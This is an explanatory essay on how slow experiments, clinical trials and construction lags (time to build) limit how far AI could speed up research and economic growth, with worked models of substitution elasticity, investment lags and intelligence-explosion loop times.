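The biggest uncertainty is in the rest of manufacturing, which includes chips, cars and aircraft. These companies run ageing tests, fatigue tests and 12-week chip production cycles, but they also employ many design engineers. In the last group, most software tests take minutes, but the high estimate allows for contract laboratories because outside customers paid research-service firms at least $27 billion.

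The survey leaves out farms, universities and government laboratories. Total US research spending was $937 billion in 2023 (NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*), so about $215 billion was spent on research outside business. Some of that pays for crop breeding and medical research, which could raise the share.

Spending is also a poor guide to delay, because a long wait can cost little. The 12-year programme to qualify alloy 617 for nuclear reactors cost about $15 million, roughly what American companies spend on research in eleven minutes. That sum hardly affects the total in the table, but without the programme, no company could have used the alloy in a high-temperature reactor under the design code.

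### Output and productivity growth

The second share depends mostly on which industries it includes. The table uses rough shares of US GDP, rounded to the nearest half per cent. The low estimate includes only industries where nearly every important new product needs a long test. The high estimate adds industries where some important new products need a long test, and industries that depend heavily on products that do.

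| Industry | Share of GDP | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and other chemicals | 2% | Counted | Counted |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 1% | Counted | Counted |
| Aircraft, ships and trains | 0.5% | Counted | Counted |
| Energy and mining | 3% | | Counted |
| Vehicles | 0.5% | | Counted |
| Chips and other electronics | 1% | | Counted |
| Construction | 4.5% | | Counted |
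| Health and social care | 7.5% | | Counted |
| Software | 2% | | |
| **Total counted** | | **3.5%** | **20%** |

Health care makes the largest difference. Hospitals rely on tested drugs and devices, but nurses spend most of their time giving existing treatments, and AI could help with that work without any new trial. The same is true in every row. For example, a farmer can harvest an existing wheat variety more cheaply next year. The 20 per cent therefore includes a lot of output that could improve without a slow test.

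Industries can also depend on slow tests without doing much research themselves. Oil and gas extraction and mining companies, excluding support services, spent only about $1 billion on research in 2023, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. They buy much of their equipment from manufacturers, whose spending on tests is counted under other industries.

Calculating the third share requires an estimate of how much research contributes to growth. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett provide one in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They start from total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. American TFP grew by about 0.8 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Official statistics attribute 0.2 percentage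 points of that to research financed by private firms, and Erdil and Barnett attribute another 0.2 to public research.

If every research dollar contributes equally and research explains half of TFP growth, the 8 to 25 per cent of research spending that goes on slow tests accounts for 4 to 12 per cent of TFP growth, or 0.03 to 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. If research explains all TFP growth, the upper end of that share rises to 25 per cent.

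But a dollar of research raises productivity more in some industries than in others. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that TFP in the computer and electronics industry grew by 12.8 per cent a year from 1987 to 2017. An industry with TFP growth that fast adds about 0.13 percentage points a year to the whole economy's TFP growth if it makes up 1 per cent of GDP, which is more than the upper estimate of 0.1. Whether chip development counts as slow therefore matters a great deal. GDP also largely misses the value of longer lives, so these figures understate what patients gain from drug trials.

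All three shares are between about 4 and 25 per cent. Better data could narrow that range, but how much a slow step holds back everything else also depends on how easily other work can replace that step.

### Why the share settles little

Economists often describe this kind of replacement with a constant-elasticity model. Suppose research output, *Y*, comes from slow tests, *W*, and all other work, *F*, both set to 1 at today's level. Then

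*Y* = (*s* × *W*ᵖ + (1 − *s*) × *F*ᵖ)^(1/*p*), where *p* = (*e* − 1)/*e*

Here *s* is the share of today's spending that goes on slow tests. The elasticity of substitution, *e*, measures how easily slow tests and other work can replace each other. If other work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to slow tests, researchers raise the ratio of other work to slow tests by about *e* per cent.

When *e* is below 1, *p* is negative, so *F*ᵖ approaches zero as *F* grows without limit. With *W* still at 1, output approaches a maximum of *s*^(1/*p*). The table shows how much output rises if slow tests make up 20 per cent of spending.

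| Elasticity, *e* | Other work 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 15 | 43 |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 24 | 625 |

When the elasticity, *e*, is 0.5, the formula is identical to Amdahl's law. When *e* is 1 or more, there is no limit. Changing the elasticity can raise the limit far more than changing the slow share. With *e* at 0.5, cutting the slow share from 25 to 8 per cent raises the limit from 4 to 12.5, whereas keeping the share at 25 per cent and raising *e* to 0.8 raises the limit to 256.

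Research gets close to the limit of 625 only at extremely high speeds. If other work goes ten times as fast, output is 3.6 times today's level with an elasticity of 0.5 and 5.6 times with an elasticity of 0.8. The elasticity matters most to people who expect AI to speed up thinking by a factor of hundreds or more.

The formula measures throughput. If *e* is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of slow tests by doing more of something else, but each slow test takes as long as before.

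It also holds the number of slow tests fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research in which people can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If a fifth of tasks still need people and *e* is 0.5, the limit rises from 5 to 25, because five times as many people work on each of those tasks. The higher limit applies when workers are scarce, but not when the constraint is serial time.

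### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to the economy, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so if AI did all of its tasks infinitely well, GDP would rise by about 1 per cent, or 2 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did a third of the economy's work infinitely well, roughly the share they assign to cognitive labour, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. Even if it did 95 per cent of tasks infinitely well, output would rise only 3.6-fold.

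These small gains assume that the set of automated tasks stays the same, but historically it has grown. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, at least 87 per cent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

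The weakest part of this history is how they measured automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

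In their forecasts, automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which the model sets at 0.5 per cent a year.

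Critics think automation will come sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13 per cent growth in 2040 and predicts at least 30 per cent. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links.

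The model's main limitation for slow tests is that its weak links are human tasks. Jones's example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. AI could eventually make that decision too, but automating every human job in a drug trial would not shorten the follow-up period.

### What is known about the elasticity

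Most of the evidence concerns the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines, which measures how easily firms replace one with the other. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many earlier estimates that finds an average of 0.3, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also change which tasks they automate. Computing has become cheaper and firms use vastly more of it than they did in 2000, yet computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3 per cent. This indirectly supports a low elasticity, since one would expect the share to fall if extra computing is a poor replacement for other inputs.

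For AI research, Tadepalli uses 0.61. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several inputs that could hold up AI progress, including computing power for experiments, and explains that each becomes a bottleneck only if the others can't easily replace it.

With a slow share of 20 per cent, elasticities from 0.3 to 0.7 give limits from 2 to 43. That range may not apply to slow tests, because none of these estimates measures how well extra thinking replaces calendar time. That elasticity probably depends on the field and on how long researchers have to find new methods. It is close to zero for the follow-up in a drug trial that is already under way. Battery researchers, however, have learned to replace most of a long test programme with early predictions. A single value of *e* for the whole economy would hide these differences.

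People's preferences also matter. If software improves a hundredfold and medicines barely change, patients will not accept better software in place of a cancer treatment. They will spend a larger share of their income on medicine, so the slow industry will become a larger part of the economy.

### Research compared with ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett think most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs. By their figures, output per hour of work grew by an average of 1.9 per cent a year, and research accounts for only 20 per cent of that growth, although it accounts for about half of growth in total factor productivity. About half of the growth in output per hour came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research.

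They acknowledge that these figures may understate the contribution of research. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, they calculate, a 1 per cent increase in research spending would eventually raise output by about 0.3 per cent, half the effect of a 1 per cent increase in labour. They still expect that using the technology only to automate research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but that it would be worth more in other uses.

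Epoch AI's second argument is that research is hard to automate completely. It went through 14 typical tasks of medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six. The others included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. Epoch AI argues that by the time AI and robots can do all these tasks, they will also be able to do many routine jobs.

If this is right, slow tests matter less to economic growth than to medicine. A company can automate its accounts or its warehouse with methods that already work, without waiting for a trial or a harvest. The share of growth that depends on slow tests would then be near the low end of the estimates.

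Some of the growth credited to capital depends on research. In standard growth models, companies keep adding machines per worker largely because better technology makes new machines worth buying. Without better technology, each additional machine of the same kind adds less output. This dependence is weaker if AI systems and robots can replace workers, because companies can then expand machines and labour together. Output could then grow a lot without new drugs or alloys, but companies would still have to build the robots, factories and power plants first.

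## Time to build in business-cycle and growth models

A new factory or power plant produces nothing until it is finished. Economists call the lag between starting an investment and having productive capital "time to build", or the gestation lag. They first studied it as a possible cause of booms and slumps, and later as something that slows economic growth.

### Böhm-Bawerk and Kalecki

In 1889, the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk built his theory of capital around time. One of his examples is a farmer who lives some way from a spring. The farmer can walk there and drink from his hands whenever he is thirsty, spend some time making a bucket, or spend much longer felling and hollowing out trees to make a channel that brings the water to his house. The slower methods eventually supply more water, but he has to get by until then. Böhm-Bawerk's term "period of production" refers to the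 average delay between the work and the finished goods.

In 1935 the Polish economist Michał Kalecki used the delay between ordering equipment and receiving it to explain business cycles. In his model, firms order more equipment when profits are high and less when they already have a lot of it. Until the equipment arrives, firms keep ordering more to fill a shortage that their earlier orders will soon end. Kalecki estimated the average lag at 0.6 years from German data, and with that lag his equations produced a cycle of about ten years.

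Suppose, for example, that shipping firms need 100 ships and have 90. Ten ships wear out each year. Each year the firms order ten replacements, plus half of any shortage or minus half of any surplus, without counting ships already on order. If a ship takes one year to build, the fleet grows to 95, then to about 98, and never exceeds 100. If it takes two years, the fleet overshoots to about 103 and soon settles. If it takes four years, the fleet reaches almost 113 in the eighth year and falls to 85 in the fifteenth, and the swings keep getting larger.

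The weak point is the ordering rule, because firms that lost money this way a few times would probably start counting the ships on order. Later economists wanted to know what effect a lag has when firms plan ahead.

### Kydland and Prescott's four quarters

Kydland and Prescott's *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982) opens by noting that economists have long known that wine is not made in a day. Hartley, Hoover and Salyer date the real business cycle school to that sentence. Its economists explain booms and slumps mainly by changes in productivity rather than in the money supply.

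In the model, households and firms look ahead and make the best plans they can. Each investment project takes four quarters, with its cost spread evenly across them. Firms cannot change a project once they have started it, so most of the investment in any quarter goes to projects they started earlier.

Suppose productivity rises for two quarters, and in each quarter firms start extra projects that cost $40 million in total. The table compares the extra spending with what it would be if projects took only one quarter.

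| Quarter | Extra spending, one-quarter projects | Extra spending, four-quarter projects | Extra finished capital, four-quarter projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | $10 million | 0 |
| 2 | $40 million | $20 million | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | $20 million | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | $20 million | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | $10 million | $40 million |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | $80 million |

Two good quarters therefore raise investment for five quarters, and the new capital raises output from the fifth quarter on. A negative shock lowers investment and output in the same way. Marginal Revolution's *Why real business cycle theory is important* (2004) credits the two economists with reviving the Austrian period of production and showing by simulation that a single negative shock can lower output for a long time.

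The construction lag contributed fairly little to the business cycles in Kydland and Prescott's model. Christiano and Todd (1996) point out in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* that Kydland and Prescott also ran the model with one-quarter projects and got mostly similar cycles. The main difference was that the capital stock lagged further behind output. In standard models of this kind, output stays high or low for several quarters mainly because economists assume that productivity shocks persist.

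The model also fitted the data less well when estimated formally. In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence*, Altug (1985) estimated a very similar model by maximum likelihood, a method that finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The results conflicted with the original ones, and the model left much of the variation in investment in structures and equipment unexplained. This is a serious failure because time to build should help to explain investment.

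Altug's estimates also implied that firms spend 70 per cent of a project's cost in the first two of its four quarters, according to *Generically Distributed Investments on Flexible Projects and Endogenous Growth* (Bambi, Di Girolami and colleagues, 2016). Other economists, however, have found that firms spend very little at first and most of the money near the end.

### Time to plan

Christiano and Todd had reason to expect low spending at first, because a firm needs drawings, finance and permits before construction starts, and these take a long time but cost little compared with the building. The large industrial projects in Mayer's 1960 survey took 22 months on average, and the first seven were spent on planning. In a 1968 study of 25 projects, Krainer found that firms spent less than 5 per cent of each project's total cost in the first three months, even though he started counting only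 when the board of directors approved the project.

They therefore changed the four-quarter model so that firms spend very little in the first quarter. The new version did better than the old one on three features of American business cycles:

- Output growth that is above average tends to stay above average for a few quarters. The correlation between one quarter's growth and the next is 0.37.
- Productivity rises and falls before hours worked do.
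- Business investment in structures and equipment lags behind output.

All three follow from the delay in planning. When productivity rises, firms want more factories but have no plans ready, so they cannot invest much more straight away. In a model without planning, people immediately work longer hours to produce the extra investment goods. With planning, they have no reason to do so until construction begins, so the increases in hours and investment, and part of the increase in output, come later.

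Planning does not delay the response to every shock. If the government temporarily buys more goods, firms in a standard model cut investment, which frees output for the government. With a planning phase, firms cannot cut investment as quickly, so people have to work more right away.

Very little of the seven months of planning in Mayer's survey was physical work, so faster architects, better software and quicker permits could shorten it a great deal. But some of the 15 months of construction went to steps they would not shorten, such as letting concrete harden.

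### How long building takes

Later measurements cover more kinds of asset, but they start and stop the clock at different points.

| Asset | Planning | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Large industrial projects, US, published 1960 | 7 months | 15 months |
| New factories, US | Not counted | About 2 years |
| Commercial buildings, US | About 18 months | About 18 months |
| Houses, Kuwait | 8 months | 18 months |
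| AI data centres, US | Not counted | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years |

Developers abandon nearly half of planned American commercial buildings before construction starts, so the 18-month planning figure covers only the projects that went ahead. The houses in the Kuwaiti study that Bambi and colleagues cite were supposed to take nine months to build but took twice as long.

The widest set of measurements comes from India. In *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, Fernandes and Rigato (2025) used records of public and private projects worth more than 10 million rupees, including steel plants, canals and office blocks. The median project took 2.5 years and the average was 3.5. A tenth took ten years or more, and a twentieth took more than 15. A project that was 1 per cent larger took 0.18 per cent longer, so one ten times as large took about one and a half times as long.

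The range for data centres comes from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which reports figures that Epoch AI compiled from satellite images and permits. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, takes around two years and a few thousand workers to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The fastest large project is xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which aimed to reach a gigawatt of power, the output of a large nuclear reactor, within 12 months. Quartz (2026) gives this as a target, so xAI may not have achieved it.

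These times understate the full lag. Epoch AI measures from when land clearing becomes visible to the first sign that the site is using electricity, which leaves out earlier planning and later commissioning and ramp-up.

A data centre also needs power, which can take longer to arrange than the building. American power projects completed in 2023 typically took almost five years from applying for a grid connection to starting commercial operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Much of that time went to queues and network studies, so it was not serial time. The Olkiluoto 3 reactor in Finland took 18 years from the start of construction to regular production. If a company builds a data centre and a power plant at the same time, it can use the data centre fully only when both are ready.

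### A growth formula with a lag

To see what these lags do to long-run growth, it helps to start with a very simple economy in which output depends only on capital. Each unit of capital, *K*, produces *A* units of output a year, and people invest a share *s* of that output. If new capital worked immediately, the stock would grow at the rate *sA*. If capital started today begins to work only after *T* years, then the capital that comes into use now is what people paid for *T* years ago:

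*K*′(*t*) = *sA* × *K*(*t* − *T*)

Here *K*′(*t*) is the increase in working capital per year at time *t*. For growth at a steady rate *g*, capital must follow *K*(*t*) = exp(*gt*), whose rate of increase is *g* exp(*gt*). Substituting both into the equation and dividing by exp(*gt*) gives *g* = *sA* exp(−*gT*), or

*g* exp(*gT*) = *sA*

In a rich country today, capital produces about a third of its value in output each year and people invest about a fifth of that output, so *sA* is roughly 0.07 before depreciation. An *sA* of 1 would mean that people invested as much each year as the existing capital was worth.

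| *sA* | *g* with no lag | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.75 | 1.10 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.39 | 1.96 | 0.93 |

These rates compound continuously, so a *g* of 0.43 means capital grows by 53 per cent in a year, and a *g* of 1.10 means it triples.

A lag of a year or two makes little difference in the first row but a large one in the last. With a two-year lag, raising *sA* tenfold, from 1 to 10, raises *g* only from 0.43 to 1.10, because people paid for today's new capital out of the income of two years ago, when the economy was smaller. Working capital two years ago was 43 per cent of what it is now if *g* is 0.43, but only 11 per cent if *g* is 1.10. Each unit of capital funds ten times as much investment, but the stock that funded today's additions was about a quarter as large relative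 to today's, so growth rises by a factor of about 2.6.

The lag also ties up wealth in unfinished projects. If people pay for each project at the start, unfinished projects are worth exp(*gT*) − 1 times the capital already in use. With a two-year lag, that is about 1.3 times when *sA* is 1 and eight times when *sA* is 10, so the more productive economy has a larger share of its wealth in unfinished projects.

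The lag slows growth without capping it, whereas the serial share in Amdahl's law caps the speedup. Each tenfold increase in *sA* adds less than 2.3/*T* to *g*, or less than 1.15 for a two-year lag and less than 0.46 for a five-year lag. At high productivity, shortening the lag therefore increases growth more than raising productivity further. If *sA* is 10, cutting the lag from two years to one increases growth as much as raising *sA* to 57 would with the lag still at two years.

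### When people choose how much to save

The formula assumes that people save the same share of output however long they have to wait for the result. In their full model, Bambi and colleagues let people choose. If people reinvested all their output, the growth rate would solve the equation above with *s* equal to 1. Calling that rate *x*, actual growth is

*g* = (*x* − *r*) / *q*

where *r* measures how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and *q* measures how strongly they want to keep their consumption even over time. With *A* at 0.077 after wear and tear, *r* at 0.017 and *q* at 2, the economy grows by 3 per cent a year if there is no lag. The table shows what happens with a lag, depending on when in a project the money is due.

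| When people pay for a project | Growth with a 2-year lag | Growth with a 5-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 2.52% | 2.04% |
| Evenly throughout | 2.74% | 2.43% |
| Mostly near the end | 2.83% | 2.78% |

If people pay for investment at the start, a five-year lag cuts growth by almost a third, to 2.04 per cent. With a fixed saving rate, the simple formula would give 2.63 per cent. The difference comes from lower saving, because a longer wait makes investment less rewarding. In the model, people invest 39 per cent of output with no lag and 29 per cent with a five-year lag.

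Paying late avoids most of the damage, since the money can be used elsewhere in the meantime. After 100 years, an economy that pays near the end of its five-year projects is about twice as rich as one that pays at the start. So a long planning phase does little harm in this model. That result depends on steady growth, which lets firms plan the factories they will need years ahead. If a new technology suddenly made a different kind of factory worth building, firms would not have the plans ready.

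### Do lags cause cycles?

A lag also makes an economy swing on its way back to steady growth. Bambi and colleagues simulated a disaster that destroys 10 per cent of the capital stock. Output falls, so people invest less, and some years later fewer projects than usual are ready. When people pay for projects at the start, output strays from its long-run path by at most 1.5 per cent with a two-year lag and 3.2 per cent with a five-year lag. Consumption stays smooth because people absorb the swings by changing how much they invest.

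These swings die out too quickly to explain business cycles. With the five-year lag, they shrink by half about every 16 months, while the main swing takes about seven and a half years. The second swing is therefore about 2 per cent as large as the first.

Bambi had already proved in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (2008) that an economy with a simple lag returns to steady growth through swings of this kind. In the same model, lower average growth goes with more volatile growth, as economists also see in real economies. Asea and Zak (1999) proved that a lag can also produce swings in the standard neoclassical growth model, where each extra machine adds less output than the one before.

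Whether the swings fade or persist depends on the length of the lag. *Unifying Time-to-Build Theory* (Bambi and Gori, 2013) examines the critical length at which an economy's behaviour changes. In continuous-time models, this change is a Hopf bifurcation, in which a steady state can lose its stability and give way to a regular cycle. The shipping firms in the earlier example pass a similar point when the building time rises from three years to four.

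Lags can therefore produce cycles in theory, but models in which they do so without repeated shocks depend heavily on assumptions about how firms decide what to order. When firms plan ahead, as in the models of Kydland and Prescott and of Bambi and colleagues, lags mostly prolong the effects of shocks from other sources.

### Lags that firms can shorten at a cost

All these models treat the lag as fixed by technology, but firms can often build faster if they pay more. Fernandes and Rigato give the example of the Pentagon, where crews worked around the clock during the Second World War to finish ahead of the original schedule. It cost $63 million instead of the budgeted $35 million.

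They also tested whether ordinary firms do this. From 2015, audits by India's central bank forced some commercial banks to set aside more money for bad loans, so firms that relied on those banks could borrow less. If building times were fixed, this should not have affected projects already under way. But firms one standard deviation more exposed to those banks were 6 per cent more likely to complete an ongoing project in any given period, and they started 7.5 per cent fewer new ones.

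Fernandes and Rigato explain why a shortage of credit makes firms build faster. Firms become more impatient for income, which is a reason to hurry, but distant income is also worth less to them, which is a reason to spend less on the project. The first effect is stronger for a nearly finished factory, because its income is close. The second can be stronger for a factory that has just been started. The Indian data fit this explanation, since firms sped up the projects closest to completion and slowed down the ones they had just begun. In the model, letting firms choose their building times makes investment 30 per cent more volatile.

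Building times for new American factories, by contrast, have differed little between booms and slumps. This may be because the two effects roughly cancel out across all projects, or because American firms were less able to speed up construction. The Indian study is stronger evidence on whether firms can change the lag, because it compares firms that faced different credit conditions at the same time.

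Differences between projects of the same kind also suggest that much of the lag is not serial time. A project's industry explained only 30 per cent of the variation in Indian building times. The slowest data centres in Epoch AI's figures took about three times as long as the fastest.

The growth formula shows when paying for speed is worthwhile. If firms spend twice as much on every project to cut a two-year lag to one year, each unit of saving buys half as much capital, which has the same effect as halving *sA*.

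| *sA* at normal cost | *g* with a 2-year lag | *g* with a 1-year lag at double the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 2.86 |

The more expensive method becomes the better choice once capital more than doubles every year, when *sA* exceeds about 2.8. It would waste money in today's economy except in an emergency, but it would be normal practice in a very productive one, so a model with a fixed lag exaggerates how much building times would hold growth back. Firms could pay for night shifts, spare parts and factory-made sections that workers only bolt together. They would still have to wait for concrete to harden and for the new plant to pass its tests, and at those growth rates even a few months' delay would mean losing a lot of output.

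## Whether fixed delays rule out explosive growth

Some researchers expect advanced AI to cause explosive growth, meaning economic growth many times faster than today's few per cent a year. They often put the threshold at 30 per cent a year. A common objection is that experiments, trials and construction take too long for growth to be that fast. This objection has four premises.

1. Some steps in research and industry have a minimum duration.
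2. These steps lie inside the loop that drives growth, so every round of improvement has to wait for them.
3. Nobody can get round them by another route.
4. The minimum is long compared with the growth that people predict.

The first premise is true for a given question and method, as five-year survival and long creep tests show. Whether the other three are true depends on the kind of growth. "Explosive" can mean a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, a growth rate that keeps rising, or just a very high rate. A delay that rules out the first kind of growth may still allow the other two.

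### Loop time

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even better machine, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Many later models describe this with an equation in which capability, *A*, grows at a rate of *kA*ʳ, where *k* is a constant. If *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If *r* is greater than 1, the percentage keeps rising, and capability would become infinite at a finite date.

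Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models expects capability to become infinite. They expect the model to stop fitting before then. He also points out that the equation treats feedback as instant, although a new AI system takes time to design and train. His term "generation time" means the loop time, the time an improvement takes to feed back into making the next improvement. If *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on are the lengths of successive loops, and *G*₁, *G*₂, *G*₃ and so on are the gains from them, he proves that capability reaches a vertical asymptote only if both of these conditions hold:

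- The loop times, *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + …, add up to a finite time.
- The gains, *G*₁ + *G*₂ + *G*₃ + …, add up to infinity.

Each loop adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many loops finish before then. That requires the loops to get shorter fast enough.

Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose digital researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, the doubling time reaches that floor before the four years are up. From then on, speed doubles every month, so it grows by a factor of 4,096 each year but never becomes infinite.

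Loop times can shrink towards zero without producing an asymptote. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years, but the total for loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on eventually exceeds any number of years. The second series therefore fails the first condition and produces no asymptote, however large the gain from each loop.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that loop times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Improving how developers train a model takes months, and rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds. The quickest loops would probably soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI took over the research and loop times fell, then settle into a much faster exponential,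 and finally level off.

Even if fixed delays rule out explosive growth, progress could still be very fast. Ord notes that a constant tenfold acceleration of AI research would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Growth with a fixed delay

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with a smooth equation. They assume that an improvement in AI software helps with research only after a delay, *D*, because training and deployment take months:

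*A*′(*t*) = *c* × *A*(*t*)^(1−*β*) × (*k* × *A*(*t* − *D*))^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the software and *A*′ is its rate of improvement. The last bracket is the research labour that the deployed AI supplies. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labour speeds up research, *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *c* and *k* are constants. The outcome depends on the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*.

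With no delay and *r* greater than 1, the software becomes infinitely good in a finite time. Li and colleagues give an example in which *r* is 1.386 and the software at first improves at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. It would reach that point in under 17 months.

Any fixed delay removes the asymptote. This can be proved by substituting *B* for *A*^*β*, which turns the equation into *B*′(*t*) = *C* × *B*(*t* − *D*)ʳ, where *C* is another constant. During the first period of length *D*, the right-hand side depends only on values of *B* from before the start, which are known and finite, so *B* grows by a finite amount. Growth in the second period depends only on values from the first, so *B* stays finite, and the same holds for every later period.

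Yet if *r* is greater than 1, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of *A* is multiplied by *r* in each period of length *D*. The table shows how long the logarithm takes to double. One doubling would take software from 100 times its original quality to 10,000 times, and the next would take it to 100 million times.

| Delay | Time for the logarithm to double if *r* is 1.386 |
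|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.4 months |
| 2 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 years | 21 years |

So in this model, a delay of a few months hardly limits growth, while a delay of ten years could keep it moderate for decades. In both cases, the curve eventually exceeds every exponential.

It is uncertain whether *r* is greater than 1. Li and colleagues cite an estimate with a 90 per cent credible interval from 0.73 to 2.09. If *r* is below 1, growth in the model is slower than exponential even with no delay, so something other than serial time limits it. Li and colleagues also warn that the proof does not cover systems with a second, instantaneous feedback channel.

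In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with a vertical asymptote to two thousand years of world population, and dated the asymptote to 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow about a decade after the forecast. The population could not have become infinite anyway, because children need years to grow up before they can have children of their own.

### Which waits are inside the loop

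Both models describe AI research, but the reasoning about loop times applies to any process that builds on its own output. If robots need at least a month to build more robots, their number cannot become infinite by any date. The values of *r* do not apply to other processes, because they come from software. Physical research also needs laboratories, materials and machine time, which do not improve automatically when the software does.

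In both models, the thing that improves also does the research. This is not true of most products that need long tests. A better heart drug does almost nothing to speed up the next trial, and a better wheat variety does not make wheat grow faster. These delays postpone benefits but do not slow a feedback loop, so the second premise fails for them.

The argument that fixed delays rule out explosive growth is stronger for chips, power plants and factories, because AI systems and robots need them to make more of themselves. Delays in producing them are therefore part of the feedback loop that would drive the growth. A chip spends about 12 weeks in the factory, and a new factory takes years to build and bring up to full output.

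The third premise fails if there is a quicker route to similar growth. Suppose the machines in an economy produce new machines by two routes. Each year, the quick route produces machines worth 20 per cent of the existing stock, which start work at once, and the slow route produces machines worth 80 per cent of it, which start work ten years later. The stock grows by 17 per cent a year with the slow route alone, 22 per cent with the quick route alone, and 30 per cent with both. The slow route can add to growth but cannot reduce it below the rate the quick route achieves alone.

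A faster route to building machines gets around a fixed delay only if its machines can do the same jobs as those from the slower route. If every machine needs a part that takes ten years to develop, the slower route limits how fast growth can be. Whether fixed delays rule out explosive growth therefore depends on how easily machines from the faster route can replace those from the slower one.

### Late arrival and slow growth

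Suppose AI systems start 10,000 drug candidates a year from 2030, a tenth of them succeed, and each success takes ten years. Patients would start getting these drugs in 2040, at a rate of 1,000 a year, about 20 times as many new drugs as the FDA approves now. If each success took fifteen years instead, the drugs would start to arrive in 2045, still at 1,000 a year.

The same is true if the number of candidates grows. If companies start 30 per cent more candidates every year, approvals will also grow by 30 per cent a year after a ten-year delay. At any time there will be about a fourteenth as many approvals as there would be without the delay, but they will grow at the same rate.

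If each drug needed 3,000 patients in phase 3, a thousand successful drugs a year would require three million volunteers a year, and the drugs that failed would require more. This limits throughput, but more hospitals or smaller trials could raise that limit.

A fixed delay slows progress when each project needs the result of the last. If researchers can design the second drug only after seeing how the first one worked in patients, a ten-year pipeline allows three generations of drugs in thirty years, no matter how many drugs they develop at the same time. In the work that led from the CTLA-4 gene to a cancer drug, almost every step depended on the result of the one before it.

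A late start also matters a lot for forecasts of a particular decade. A pipeline that takes ten years to produce its first drugs will deliver none in that time, even if it delivers 1,000 a year from the eleventh year on.

### A century of progress in a decade

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. That period begins when there are AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

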